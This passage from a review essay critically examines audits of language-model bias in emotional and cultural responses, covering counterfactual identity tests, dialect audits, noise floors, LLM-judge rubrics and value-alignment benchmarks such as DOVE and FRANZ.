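Using Japanese, Chinese or Hindi for the Eastern personas raised alignment in 15 of the 30 combinations. Alignment rose every time for the small DeepSeek model and fell every time for GPT-4o. These results and the Spanish and Japanese results above make it hard to argue that using the local language generally produces more authentic answers.

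The human reference data are also weaker here than in the survey of social emotions. The clinical studies indicate the direction of the East-West difference but include no human answers to the same task, so nobody knows how often Japanese patients would choose fatigue from this list. Sakai and colleagues note that the difference depends on whether patients fill in a questionnaire or talk to an interviewer.

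Treating "the East" as one group is also doubtful. In *Sino-India difference in collectivism and its association with cultural heritage concerning argumentation*, Chinese participants tended more strongly than Americans towards engaging over disengaging emotions (1.38 against 0.63), but Indians tended less strongly that way (0.19). The study measured emotions, not symptoms, but it is a good reason to report India, China and Japan separately.

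### Shared meanings, different reactions

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*. They examined the internal activity of two models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, while the models processed emotional words in English and Chinese. They used sparse autoencoders, which break this activity into thousands of features that people can often interpret.

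The researchers collected the features that respond to words for 26 emotions, such as joy and fear, and used them to arrange the words on a three-dimensional map. The map's dimensions correlated with human ratings of valence and arousal in both languages. This correlation is less striking because the method used each word's emotion label to draw the map, and words for joy are naturally more pleasant than words for fear.

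A second test is more convincing. Wu and colleagues used the features to predict human ratings of 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words. Emotional features common to both languages predicted the ratings about as well as the full set did. A predictor trained on one language also worked on the other, though less accurately, and valence was easier to predict than arousal. When the researchers amplified one emotion's features while a model was writing, its sentences expressed more of that emotion, so the features affect what the model writes.

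These findings concern the meanings of words, so they are compatible with the failures above. A model can represent pride as pleasant and anger as agitated, in English and in Chinese, without being able to predict whether a Chilean would show pride after an exam. The emotions a kiss on the cheek arouses depend on who is greeting whom and what their families usually do, and a word's place on the map doesn't include that information.

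The two studies also use different measures. Wu and colleagues report correlations, which stay high even if a model exaggerates every emotion by the same amount. Bhattacharyya and colleagues compare levels, so the same exaggeration would count as an error. When they tested an equally broad pattern, such as whether people express pleasant emotions more than unpleasant ones, all six models agreed with the human data.

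Nobody has yet made both measurements on the same model. An auditor could give Gemma 2 the Japanese version of the scene with the kisses and check whether its features for embarrassment activate. If they do and the model still answers "happiness", it has the relevant association but fails to use it. Miao and colleagues found a similar failure in models that could work out a user's country but still answered in the wrong units.

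## Experiments that change only the user's identity

In the experiments on emotion, the model mostly played another person, such as a Mexican or a depressed patient from Japan. In ordinary use, the model answers as itself, but information about the user may change its answer. Auditors test for this by changing only the user's identity in the prompt. Researchers call this a counterfactual test because it estimates how the model would have answered if someone else had written the same words.

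The method is older than chatbots. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites a 2004 experiment in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers CVs that were identical except for the names. CVs with White-sounding names received more call-backs than those with Black-sounding names. Auditors likewise attribute the average difference in a model's replies to the user's identity, although identity is usually not the only difference between the prompts, and replies vary even when the prompts are identical.

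### Labels, names and dialects

An auditor has to choose how the model learns who the user is. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared four common ways of doing this:

| Cue | Example from the study |
|---|---|
| Label | A note that the user is a Black male |
| Name | A note that the user's name is Tyrone |
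| Dialect | "I done had unexplained weight loss" instead of "I have had" |
| Earlier conversation | A chat about converting a Cadillac Escalade to electric power |

Researchers sent 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. The prompts asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether some treatment was illegal, and none of the correct answers depended on race or gender. For each prompt, the researchers measured how much adding a cue about the user's identity changed the model's answer.

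The type of cue mattered more than the race it signalled. Across prompts, the shifts for Black and White users had a correlation of about 0.98 when the type of cue was the same, compared with about 0.66 when the race stayed the same and the cue changed. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave clearly conflicting results about which race the model favoured. An auditor using a single cue would have reached a different conclusion from the one most cues supported about a third of the time.

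One reason is that models often fail to infer the user's identity from hints. When asked to guess the user's race, Llama and GPT-5.2 correctly identified more than 99 percent of the users labelled as Black. Llama identified 14.5 percent from dialect and GPT-5.2 identified 9.7 percent, and both identified less than 2 percent from earlier conversations. A test based on earlier conversations can therefore find no racial bias simply because the model did not identify the user's race.

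A model can also respond to dialect without inferring race. OLMo never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models, presumably because OLMo was reacting to the grammar. The reason hardly matters to a user who gets worse advice, but it matters to developers because training the model to ignore race would not fix the problem.

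Labels are the easiest cue to control but the least natural, since few people tell a chatbot their race and sex. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared six cues and found that highly explicit ones produced stronger bias than implicit ones. Tests that use labels may therefore overstate the bias most users experience.

### Auditing a shopping assistant in six dialects

Users can choose not to reveal their race or nationality, but they always write in some dialect. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* describes a test for quality-of-service harms, which occur when a product works less well for some people than for others. Outsiders can run the test because it requires only the ability to send messages to the chatbot. The auditor collects questions that the chatbot's users actually ask, rewrites them in several dialects, sends each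 version repeatedly and compares the quality of the replies.

Ideally, speakers of each dialect would write the questions. As a cheaper substitute, the researchers recommend Multi-VALUE, a program that rewrites text using grammatical rules documented by linguists. They advise against rewriting with a language model, because models exaggerate dialect features. Tonneau and colleagues used GPT-5 nano, though a native speaker of African American English reviewed its output. Some of the large effect of dialect in their study could still come from rewrites that contain unusually many dialect features.

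The researchers tested the framework on Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. They translated questions published by Amazon into Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English, and compared Rufus's replies with those to the "Standard" American originals. They also removed capitals and punctuation and added typos, as hurried shoppers do. Rufus gave lower-quality replies to questions in the five other dialects, and typos widened the gap. On the page for a jacket, for example, it correctly answered "is this jacket machine washable?" but responded to "this here jacket machine washable?" with links to other jackets.

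This is one of the clearer results in the field, because both shoppers want the same fact and only one of them got it.

### The same story from 315 people

Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, applied the counterfactual design to empathy. They took 300 short accounts of real emotional experiences from ISEAR, an international survey of about 3,000 people, and attached them to invented users who varied in age (six groups), gender (four) and culture (eight regions, such as "Confucian" and "Latin America"). Each attribute could also be left out, which gives 7 × 5 × 9 = 315 combinations.

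The user told the model something like "I am a 0-17 age category, Protestant Europe culture and male gender", and then gave the account. Depending on the task, the model either named the emotion in a single word or wrote a reply. The models were Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

A published word list turned each emotion word into eight intensities between 0 and 1. "Angry", for instance, scores 0.824 for anger and 0.469 for disgust. For the replies, the researchers used EPITOME, an automatic scoring system that rates three features from 0 to 2:

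- **Emotional reaction:** how strongly the reply expresses feeling for the user.
- **Interpretation:** how well it conveys an understanding of what the user described.
- **Exploration:** how far it explores feelings and experiences that the user did not mention.

The effect of an attribute is an average treatment effect, a term from medical trials:

effect = average over all accounts of (score with the attribute − score without it)

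When the researchers test an attribute on its own, they compare a user who has it with a user with no stated identity. When they combine attributes, they compare, for example, a young Confucian woman with a young woman of unstated culture, and average such comparisons over all ages and genders.

The models had instructions to consider the user's background and to answer "based on my description and identity". The study therefore measures how models respond when told to use an identity. It does not show whether a passing mention of Korea would change their replies without such instructions.

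### Fewer questions for Confucian users

The models identified less anger and more sadness in the same account when the user came from a Confucian culture. For example, when the emotion was left blank, a model filled in "angry" for an English-speaking user and "upset" for one from a Confucian culture.

The paper's text gives emotion intensity for these users as "around 0.40 below the base state", but its detailed results for anger range from −0.006 to −0.047, so the figure in the text is probably ten times too large. Llama's shift of −0.035 is about the same as 13 of the 300 answers changing from "angry" to a word with no anger in it. If repeated tests show the same shift, the tendency is real, but a user would rarely notice it.

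The replies changed much more. This table shows the effect of a Confucian identity on anger (scale 0 to 1) and exploration (0 to 2):

| Model | Anger, culture alone | Anger, combined | Exploration, culture alone | Exploration, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | −0.035 | −0.041 | −0.606 | −0.512 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.036 | −0.012 | −0.840 | −0.434 |
| DeepSeek V3 | −0.047 | −0.022 | −0.713 | −0.463 |
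| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.006 | −0.034 | −0.226 | −0.421 |

A drop of 0.84 on a scale of 2 is large, but exploration fell nearly as much for African-Islamic users as for Confucian ones, and slightly more with Llama. It fell even for Protestant Europeans, by between 0.09 and 0.51. Only the English-speaking label left exploration about the same as with no label, which suggests that the models reply by default as they would to an English speaker.

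Malik and colleagues emphasise that effects shrink or reverse when attributes combine. For exploration, the Confucian effect shrank in three models and grew in Gemini. The results for age and gender probably explain this. In GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek, every age and gender label lowered exploration by itself, so the comparison user's exploration was already lower before the culture was added. In Gemini, every such label raised exploration, so it had further to fall. A smaller effect when attributes combine therefore does not mean that the model treats people with several stated attributes more equally.

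The evidence for the reversals is weaker. In Llama, the effect of "male" on anger went from −0.005 to +0.003, and that of "female" from +0.007 to −0.006. A shift of 0.007 amounts to two or three accounts out of 300. The researchers set the temperature to 0 to limit randomness, but they do not report how much the answers vary between runs, so shifts this small could be noise.

Another reason for caution is that the models named the emotion the writer had reported only 13 to 19 percent of the time (12 to 18 percent in the text). Random guessing among the survey's seven emotions would be right about 14 percent of the time. However, the models could answer with any word and only exact matches counted, so "frustrated" would be marked wrong for anger. The low accuracy may therefore reflect the scoring more than the models. But with accuracy this low, the emotion shifts cannot show whose feelings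 the models understand better.

The paper's summary table is also unreliable. It appears to swap the gender and culture rows, and it lists the effect of being over 55 on exploration in Llama as −0.667, while the detailed table lists it as −0.206. The figures above come from the detailed tables.

### Headlines under racial personas

AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026), in *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, found a more consistent pattern. They told GPT-5.4 mini, Nemotron 3 Nano, Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 4.5 to pretend to be one of twelve people who differed in race, gender and age. The models then rated their reaction to 600 news headlines on six scales, such as calm, neutral or angry. Half the headlines were false, and every headline appeared with and without a note saying whether it was true.

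The researchers ran every prompt six times, with the options in every possible order, and kept a rating only if at least four runs agreed. In 82 of 84 statistically significant comparisons, the models assigned more negative emotions to Black personas than to White ones. Both exceptions came from Claude, after a note saying that the headline was false.

A model might portray a Black person as more upset because some headlines concern racism or policing. To check this, two researchers marked every headline about race, immigration or policing, and the team analysed the other 558 separately. The gap was just as large for these headlines. The median odds ratio was 0.59, which means that if a White persona had a 50 percent chance of a more positive rating, a Black persona's chance would be about 37 percent. This points to an association between Black people and negative emotion that doesn't depend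 on the topic of the news.

The model speaks as these personas, so the study does not show that a Black user would get a gloomier reply. AlDahoul and colleagues also have no ratings from real people, and they say the differences should not be read as evidence of how Black people react to news. The result matters most for products in which a model speaks for people, such as simulated survey respondents.

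### An audit that found no difference in pain ratings

The pain-management audit had a very different result. Its main study tested 14 models on 50 cases written by a clinician. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and some were tested in several settings. Each case appeared with eight patients, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, identified by a label or a first name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to offer an opioid, and at what dose. A smaller first study used four open-weight models and six cases.

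None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The largest difference in pain ratings on the 50 cases was 0.17 points. Within single models, six differences remained significant after a less strict correction, and in all six the model rated a Black patient's pain higher or offered the patient an opioid more often.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was tested in both this audit and the headline study. It attributed more negative emotions to Black personas in most conditions, but its pain ratings showed no reliable racial difference. These findings are compatible because the model had to imagine a person's feelings from a label in one task and was given a detailed medical case in the other. Finding no bias in one task therefore doesn't establish that the model is unbiased in the other.

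The first study also shows that a single name can skew results. Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate everyone else's pain slightly higher than a White man's. The researchers had used two White male names, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh, and nearly all of the difference came from comparisons with Greg Baker. If they had used only that name, they might have reported a bias against White men.

### How often a model disagrees with itself

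Many audits report a flip rate, the share of cases in which the model's decision changes when the user's identity changes. But a model may also change its decision when given the same prompt again, and the rate at which this happens is called the noise floor.

The rate at which a model's decisions change between identical runs can be high. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a medical AI agent ten times on each of sixteen invented cases without changing anything. Two runs disagreed 8.7 percent of the time on average, and the rate varied by decision, from 2.2 percent for sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9 percent for urging caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent. In the pain audit's first study, Gemma's opioid decision differed between two runs of an identical prompt 17.9 percent of the time. When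 the patient's labelled identity changed between runs, the decision differed 19.3 percent of the time.

It is tempting to conclude that identity made almost no difference. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why that does not follow. For a yes-or-no decision:

expected flip rate = average noise floor of the two identities + (difference in probability)²

Suppose a model offers an opioid to Greg in 50 percent of runs and to Jamal in 60 percent. Two runs for Greg disagree half the time. One run for Greg and one for Jamal also disagree half the time:

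Only Jamal gets the opioid: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30

Only Greg gets the opioid: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20

The flip rate is 0.50, the same as Greg's noise floor, even though the model favours Jamal by ten percentage points. The flip rate misses this bias because it ignores the direction of the flips, 30 of which favour Jamal and 20 Greg. Auditors should therefore count the flips in each direction or compare averages, as the pain audit also did. Even then, opposite biases in different cases can cancel out.

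### What a null result establishes

An audit that finds no difference may simply have been too small. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that an audit would have a good chance of finding. The pain audit defines it for an 80 percent chance and the usual 5 percent significance level:

minimum detectable effect = 2.80 × s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences between paired replies, and n is the number of pairs. With 30 pairs per identity, the first study could detect a gap of about 14 percentage points in opioid decisions for Ministral 3 14B. Detecting a gap half that size would take four times as many pairs. The 14-point figure is optimistic because the 30 pairs came from only six cases, and five runs of one case give less information than five separate patients. When the researchers analyzed the results by case instead of by pair, they could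 not rule out gaps of about 20 points.

An auditor needs an equivalence test to show that two groups get nearly the same treatment. The auditor chooses a margin too small to matter and checks whether the range of plausible differences (here, the 90 percent confidence interval) lies inside it. The pain audit used a margin of one point out of ten, half the change that an earlier study of chronic pain had found clinically important. This margin is generous, but 237 of the 238 differences on the 50 cases also fit within a quarter of a point. For offering an opioid, 229 of the 238 fit within ten percentage points. The audit therefore provides strong evidence of equal pain ratings but weaker evidence of equal prescribing.

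Even a narrow interval can be uninformative if the answer had no room to change. In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied it every time. Llama 3.2 3B gave each case one fixed rating regardless of the patient. On the 50 cases, nine of the 17 model configurations offered the White man an opioid at least 95 percent of the time, so they could hardly offer one to anyone else more often.

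The audit also did not analyse the one-sentence explanation that came with each answer, so it could have missed a model that rated two patients' pain equally but wrote about one of them with more sympathy.

### Should everyone get the same reply?

Malik and colleagues leave open whether a model should give every user the same empathetic response or fit it to the person. The case for giving everyone the same response is strongest when the user wants a fact or a fair decision, such as whether the law entitles her to overtime pay. When the user wants comfort, the argument is that a cultural label is weak evidence about one person, and that the user never sees the reply someone else would have got. If a model asks a Korean student fewer questions because of her culture, she cannot object, because she does not know it made that assumption.

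Dunivin, Han and Bollenbacher (2026), in *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation*, argue that a model that ignores identity falls back on hidden defaults and so is not neutral. Gender affects how children show distress and how readily adults consider autism or ADHD, so a model that disregards it may underdiagnose these conditions, as human experts have for decades. Dunivin et al. accept that using identity carelessly leads to stereotyping. They propose a model that considers which identities might matter, states its assumptions, asks for missing information and invites correction.

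The two sides disagree less than it seems, mainly about how much a model may infer from a label or a name. Few people want a model to recommend lower salaries for women, or would insist that it offer the same condolences to mourners in Ohio and Hamburg. The dialect framework's standard of equal quality for everyone is a sensible starting point because it allows the wording to differ. However, it does not settle what quality means for someone in mourning, which the people concerned should decide.

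Some evidence also suggests that hidden adaptation backfires. In *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025), users were less satisfied with a companion chatbot that covertly matched their writing style than with one that kept a fixed style, and they found the matching chatbot less personalised. The study concerned style rather than culture, but it supports the idea that a model should be open about adapting.

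### Telling adaptation from stereotyping

A counterfactual test shows that a reply changed, but not whether it improved. To help judge this in medicine, Bellibatlu and colleagues listed in advance the differences a clinician could defend for each combination of identity and task. They also designed control prompts with a sham attribute to show how much adding any label would change the answer.

An auditor can then check whether the change matches real differences between people. In Malik and colleagues' study, it did not. The models attributed the least anger to Confucian users, but in the Gallup polls the researchers used for comparison, people in Confucian countries scored the same on anger as those in Catholic Europe and higher than those in Protestant Europe. The polls measure emotions in general rather than reactions to a particular event, so this is a rough check.

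A reply adapted to the user's identity should also address what the user wrote. For each identity, Malik and colleagues measured how far the replies shifted from those given when no culture was named, then divided that shift by the variation among the replies for that identity. A ratio above 1 suggests that the identity shaped the replies more than the user's account did. Confucian culture was the only attribute above 1 in all four models, from 1.02 in GPT-4o mini to 1.59 in Llama. The words most typical of Llama's replies to these users were "filial" and "piety", which are probably irrelevant to a problem such as a student's broken bicycle.

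An auditor could also have the user contradict the expectation. Suppose the woman in Hamburg adds that she would like to hear something hopeful. A model that adapts to her would write the more cheerful reply, while one that relies on a stereotype about Germans would keep dwelling on her loss. None of the experiments above included such a message, though it would add only one sentence to the prompt.

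## Analysis of stance and tone in freely written answers

Most people who consult a chatbot get several paragraphs of prose, which can come across as cold, preachy or falsely chummy even when the advice is sound. To measure these qualities in thousands of replies, auditors have to turn each reply into numbers. The older method uses a classifier, a fairly small model trained on texts that people have labelled, which returns a confidence for each label, such as 0.8 for anger. Auditors now often write a rubric and have an LLM judge apply it, because they can change a rubric in an afternoon, whereas they would need thousands of new labels to retrain a classifier.

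A rubric can measure how strongly a reply shows some quality without treating any reply as correct. *PLURAL* (2026), for example, uses answers to 900 open-ended dilemmas and scores how far each one leans towards cultural traits such as planning for the future. But the rubric's wording must be unambiguous. Jeripity Venkata had the judges score individualism, autonomy, deference to authority and family orientation separately, but the prompt explained the scale only once, with 1 as "strongly collectivist" and 5 as "strongly individualist". The average family score was 2.77, which the paper interprets as advice that neglects family duty. By the prompt's wording, it would mean advice that slightly favours the family, and the scores alone can't show which reading the judges used.

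### The emotions in tweets by 36 models

He et al. were, to their knowledge, the first to systematically audit the emotional and moral tone of models' writing. They collected tweets about COVID-19 and Roe v. Wade, the US Supreme Court's 1973 abortion ruling, and classified the writers as liberal or conservative by the political leaning of the news outlets they shared. Each of 36 models, including GPT-3.5, then wrote 2,000 tweets on each subtopic, such as mask mandates, in response to ten differently worded prompts.

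One classifier scored all the tweets for eleven emotions, and another scored them for five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The emotion classifier had an F1 score of 0.71 on standard test data and an average accuracy above 90 percent on a sample of the abortion tweets. The accuracy figure is less reassuring than it looks, because a classifier that never detected any emotion would be right 91 percent of the time if a typical tweet expressed one of the eleven.

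The moral classifier had an F1 score of 0.71 on a sample of the COVID-19 tweets. Its training data included tweets from the collections under study, so it may classify the human tweets more accurately than the models' tweets, which could exaggerate the difference between them.

The alignment between a model and a group is one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance between the emotions in their tweets, averaged over all topics. To allow for similar emotions, the researchers used a wheel of emotions devised by the psychologist Robert Plutchik:

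similarity = 1 − (angle between the two emotions / 180°)

Emotions a quarter-turn apart count as half alike, and opposite emotions as not alike at all.

### The partisan gap as a yardstick

An alignment of 0.7 is hard to interpret by itself, so He and colleagues compared it with the alignment between liberals and conservatives. These groups disagree strongly, so a model that is further from each of them than they are from each other represents both poorly. This was true of nearly all the models, and GPT-3.5 was even further from the two groups than the base models were.

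On COVID-19, all the models were closer to liberals than to conservatives, while on abortion they had no consistent lean. Suppose, hypothetically, that liberals and conservatives have an alignment of 0.85 with each other, and that a model scores 0.70 with liberals and 0.66 with conservatives. The model leans liberal by 0.04, but both its scores are at least 0.15 below the alignment between the two groups, so calling it "liberal" would miss most of what makes its tweets unusual.

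Asking models for a tweet from a liberal or conservative viewpoint improved their alignment somewhat. On COVID-19, 8 of the 12 instruction-tuned models moved closer to the group named in the prompt, but they remained misaligned and the liberal lean persisted. The request hardly affected base models.

People can disagree about a policy and still express the same emotions about it, so the partisan gap in emotion is a stricter yardstick than it sounds. *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026) found that toxic posts from the left and the right on the same issue expressed broadly similar emotions, with anger usually the most common. If the same is true of the tweets that He and colleagues collected, the partisan gap is small, and a model's emotional tone could differ from that of either side by more than this gap without sounding very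 strange.

Some of the distance may also come from the task. People often tweet about mask mandates because something has just annoyed or frightened them, whereas the models were asked for their thoughts on a topic. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) uses a better design. It collects replies by 1,186 politically active users of X, formerly Twitter, and has models imitate each user replying to the same tweet. Because the person and the model react to the same thing, differences in toxicity or vocabulary are easier to interpret. The 36-model study does not seem to have been directly replicated on newer models.

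Stance and tone also need separate scores because they can move in opposite directions. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) links generative AI to political comments that are more polarised in content but less hostile. The drop in hostility remained when the researchers analysed only comments they had classified as human-written, although such classification is imperfect.

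### Essays from four countries

Tweets are usually too short to express more than one or two values. *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compares longer texts. Its framework, DOVE, draws on 15,213 essays, blog posts and forum answers by people in the United States, China, Japan and South Korea. The texts cover 824 topics, such as what makes a good romantic partner. A model writes on the same topics, and its score for a country shows how closely the values in its writing match those in that country's texts.

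The researchers built their list of values from texts rather than starting with a fixed one. They used GPT-5.2 to describe the values in each of about 10,700 texts, most of them written by people. The descriptions were short sentences, such as that the author values clear rules for children's use of technology. Software grouped sentences with similar meanings, and each group became a named "code". The researchers refined the codes over several rounds, using a smaller model to try to reconstruct the texts from their topics and codes. They merged codes that applied to few texts, so "Filial Respect" and "Filial Piety", for example, became "Filial Devotion". They split codes that applied to many texts if the reconstructions were not improving. The final list has 213 codes.

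To score a text, DOVE assigns each value sentence mainly to the codes it most resembles. Averaging over sentences and texts gives the mix of values for a country or a model. DOVE then compares the two mixes using a variant of the Wasserstein distance in which some of the earth can stay unmatched for a penalty, so that a few eccentric blog posts do not dominate. Moving earth from one value to another has this cost:

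cost = difference in meaning × (1 − overlap)

The overlap measures how often the two values occur together in human texts from that country. Suppose that diligence and family duty differ by 0.6 in meaning, with an overlap of 0.25 in Korean texts and 0.05 in American ones. The penalty is 0.45 for South Korea and 0.57 for the United States, so stressing diligence where people stress family duty lowers a model's score less for South Korea. Most distances are below 0.1, so the published score is (0.1 − distance) × 10, which is 1 for a perfect match.

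### How well DOVE's scores hold up

Lee and colleagues applied DOVE to twelve open-weight models with 7 to 22 billion parameters, three from each of the four countries. They then checked whether a model's score for a country predicted how well it recognised language that people there find offensive. The average correlation was 0.32, compared with 0.24 for the best of five rival tests and 0.16 for a test based on the World Values Survey.

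DOVE did better than its rivals, but with twelve models, a single correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Averaging over several datasets helps, though the same twelve models appear in all of them. A more capable model might also write more convincing essays and recognise more insults without matching any group's values.

DOVE detected a deliberate change in how a model answered. When the researchers told a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to play a person from one of the four countries, the model's score for that country rose by 5.6 percent on average, while its score for culturally distant countries fell by 5.4 percent.

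The evidence is much weaker when DOVE compares different models. The researchers treat China, Japan and South Korea as similar to each other and the United States as distinct, so a model's score for Japan should predict its score for South Korea better than its score for the United States. The correlations for similar pairs were only 0.009 higher than those for distinct pairs, about the same gap as in the World Values Survey test. Lee and colleagues call the result acceptable, but one would expect the same result if the differences between models mostly reflected noise or something general, such as how human their essays sound.

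The human texts also differ in more than culture. The Korean sources include petitions, and the American ones include answers on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. A petitioner and someone giving cooking tips will stress different values wherever they live. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) defines a community's values on a question as a weighted average:

community's mix of values = sum over all members of (member's share of the community × member's mix of values)

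Prolific bloggers account for a large share of the human-written texts in DOVE, which include nothing by people who never write online. The paper warns that estimates based on few human observations can be unreliable, and DOVE averages only 1.6 Korean texts per topic.

### Questions from 57 Reddit communities

DOVE measures which values a text expresses. Pawar and colleagues instead measure how a reply addresses the person who asked. Their framework, FRANZ, has four dimensions, shown here with illustrative examples:

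| Dimension | What the judge looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Insider positioning | The reply speaks as a member of the community | "We usually bring fruit when we visit" |
| Generalising language | The reply attributes a trait or habit to a whole group | "Koreans respect their elders" |
| Human-like cues | The reply suggests feelings, a past or a relationship | "I understand how frustrating that is" |
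| Conversational maxims | The reply is well supported, the right length, on topic and clear | A short, direct answer with a reason |

The researchers took thirteen human-like cues from earlier work and dropped those that involve a body, such as touching or eating. The nine they kept include empathy and validation (affirming the user's feelings or opinions). The philosopher Paul Grice proposed the maxims in 1975 as principles of cooperative conversation.

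The questions form SQUARE, a dataset of 376,350 posts from forums about India, China, the Philippines, the United States, South Korea, Russia and Turkey. Slightly more than half come from the Indian forums. Some forums are doubtful proxies for their country. The researchers assigned r/IndianCountry to India, but it is a forum for Native Americans, and one of the seven Chinese forums is about laser cutters. Language is the largest category of questions for China, and many of those probably come from foreigners learning Chinese.

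Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Ministral 3 14B answered every question, which produced about 1.1 million replies and 16 million labels. The models received the post and the forum's name but no persona prompt. The name often reveals the country, so the test does not measure purely default behaviour.

### Stable differences between the three models

Most replies from all three models took an outsider's stance, avoided generalisations and contained few human-like cues. Ministral took an insider's stance about 11 percentage points more often than the other two. To see whether such differences were stable, Pawar and colleagues compared the models within the three most common question categories of each country, 21 combinations in all. The table counts the combinations in which the usual leader was significantly ahead of both other models:

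| Feature | Usual leader | Combinations led, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Insider positioning | Ministral | 19 |
| Generalising language | Ministral | 19 |
| Validation | Gemma | 17 |
| Staying on topic | Gemma | 16 |
| Empathy | Gemma | 11 |

Ministral and Llama would reply to the same person in different manners, whatever the country or topic. The rankings do not show how large the differences are, and with up to 45,715 questions in a combination, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant.

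Llama 3.1 8B judged every dimension except generalising language, so its scores might have been biased towards its own replies. However, it ranked them last for staying on topic in all 21 combinations. This is some evidence against such a bias, although that judge was the least reliable of all.

The rankings do not show which manner is better. A chatbot belongs to no community, so it makes a false claim when it says "we" to a Filipino user, even if the reply sounds friendlier. SQUARE could provide a human reference, because every post in it received at least one comment on Reddit. Using the same judges on those comments would show how often community members speak as insiders when they answer the same questions.

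### Do insider replies show more empathy?

Pawar and colleagues also measured how often two features occur together:

Δ = P(effect present | cause present) − P(effect present | cause absent)

"Cause" and "effect" are only labels here, because the formula measures association. Take 1,000 invented replies:

| | Empathetic | Not empathetic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Outsider | 80 | 720 | 800 |

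Δ is 60/200 − 80/800 = 0.20 when insider positioning is treated as the cause, and 60/140 − 140/860 = 0.27 when empathy is.

In the real data, insider replies were more likely to be labelled empathetic, validating and emotional, and replies with those cues were more likely to be labelled insider. The strength of the link varied by country. Where both directions were significant, the link was usually stronger when the emotional cue was treated as the cause. In the example above, that asymmetry arises only because empathetic replies are rarer than insider ones, and a similar difference in frequency may fully explain it in the real data too.

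The link between an insider stance and empathy could partly come from shared wording. For example, "I understand how frustrating that is" is evidence of empathy, and the word "I" also suggests an insider. The paper argues in its discussion that the link is not a prompting artefact, because separate judges labelled the two features. It is more cautious in its limitations section, because both judges are the same Llama model and respond to the same first-person phrases.

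Pawar and colleagues add that the insider prompt includes an instruction not to classify on pronouns alone. The printed prompt has only a weaker instruction, not to "simply list the pronouns used" when explaining the choice, and it defines insiders partly by their use of "I", "we" and "us". Both of its worked examples, about teachers and nurses, also depend on pronouns. The prompt contains only the reply, without the question or the country, so the judge may be unable to identify the community the writer is supposed to belong to.

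An auditor could test this by writing four versions of the same reply, with and without sympathy, each with and without the first person. "That sounds frustrating" expresses sympathy without an "I", and "I would take the train" has an "I" without sympathy. If the insider label changes with the pronoun but not with the sympathy, most of the link comes from the wording. A judge from another model family should also score the four versions.

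### Checking the judges against people

The two annotators who checked FRANZ's judges marked the labels on 150 replies per dimension as correct or incorrect. The table shows how often each of them accepted the labels:

| Label | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | 75% | 100% |
| Outsider | 99% | 96% |
| Generalising | 71% | 71% |
| Not generalising | 100% | 98% |
| Empathy (present or absent) | 94% | 95% |
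| Validation (present or absent) | 83% | 87% |
| Right amount of information | 71% | 82% |
| Staying on topic | 51% | 73% |

The judge's labels for whether a reply stayed on topic matched the first annotator's about half the time, roughly the rate expected by chance. The second annotator accepted 22 percentage points more of the judge's labels, so the two annotators must have disagreed about at least 33 of the 150 replies. Part of the problem may be that "on topic" is hard to define for a rambling Reddit post.

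High percentages can also mislead when a feature is rare, as with the emotion classifier. Separate figures for positive and negative labels, like those for insider and outsider, are more informative because an auditor can use them to correct a measured rate:

true share = (share labelled insider × accuracy of those labels) + (share labelled outsider × error rate of those labels)

Suppose the judge labels 20 percent of replies as insider. The true share would be 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.01 = 16 percent by the first annotator's standard and 0.20 × 1.00 + 0.80 × 0.04 = 23 percent by the second's. The choice of annotator alone changes the estimate by 7 points, which is not much less than Ministral's 11-point lead.

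This check used only Llama's replies, so it doesn't show whether the judge is equally accurate on Ministral's, on which the main finding depends. The annotators also saw the judge's label before giving their own, which probably made them more inclined to agree with it. It would be better for annotators to label the replies before seeing the judge's labels, and then compare the two.

Another check is to use a different model as the judge. When Pawar and colleagues ran Gemma on a test set with the same prompts, its labels agreed with Llama's 73 percent of the time. Lee and colleagues tried three models for extracting values in DOVE, and the correlation with recognising offensive language stayed between 0.28 and 0.32. DOVE's main result therefore depends little on which of the three models extracts the values.

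The human checks of DOVE covered only Korean and English texts, although Chinese and Japanese texts make up 43 percent of its human material. The three annotators were native Korean speakers who also knew English. They found 90.6 percent of GPT-5.2's value sentences appropriate and judged that it had captured all the core values in 80 percent of the texts.

### Whose idea of a good answer?

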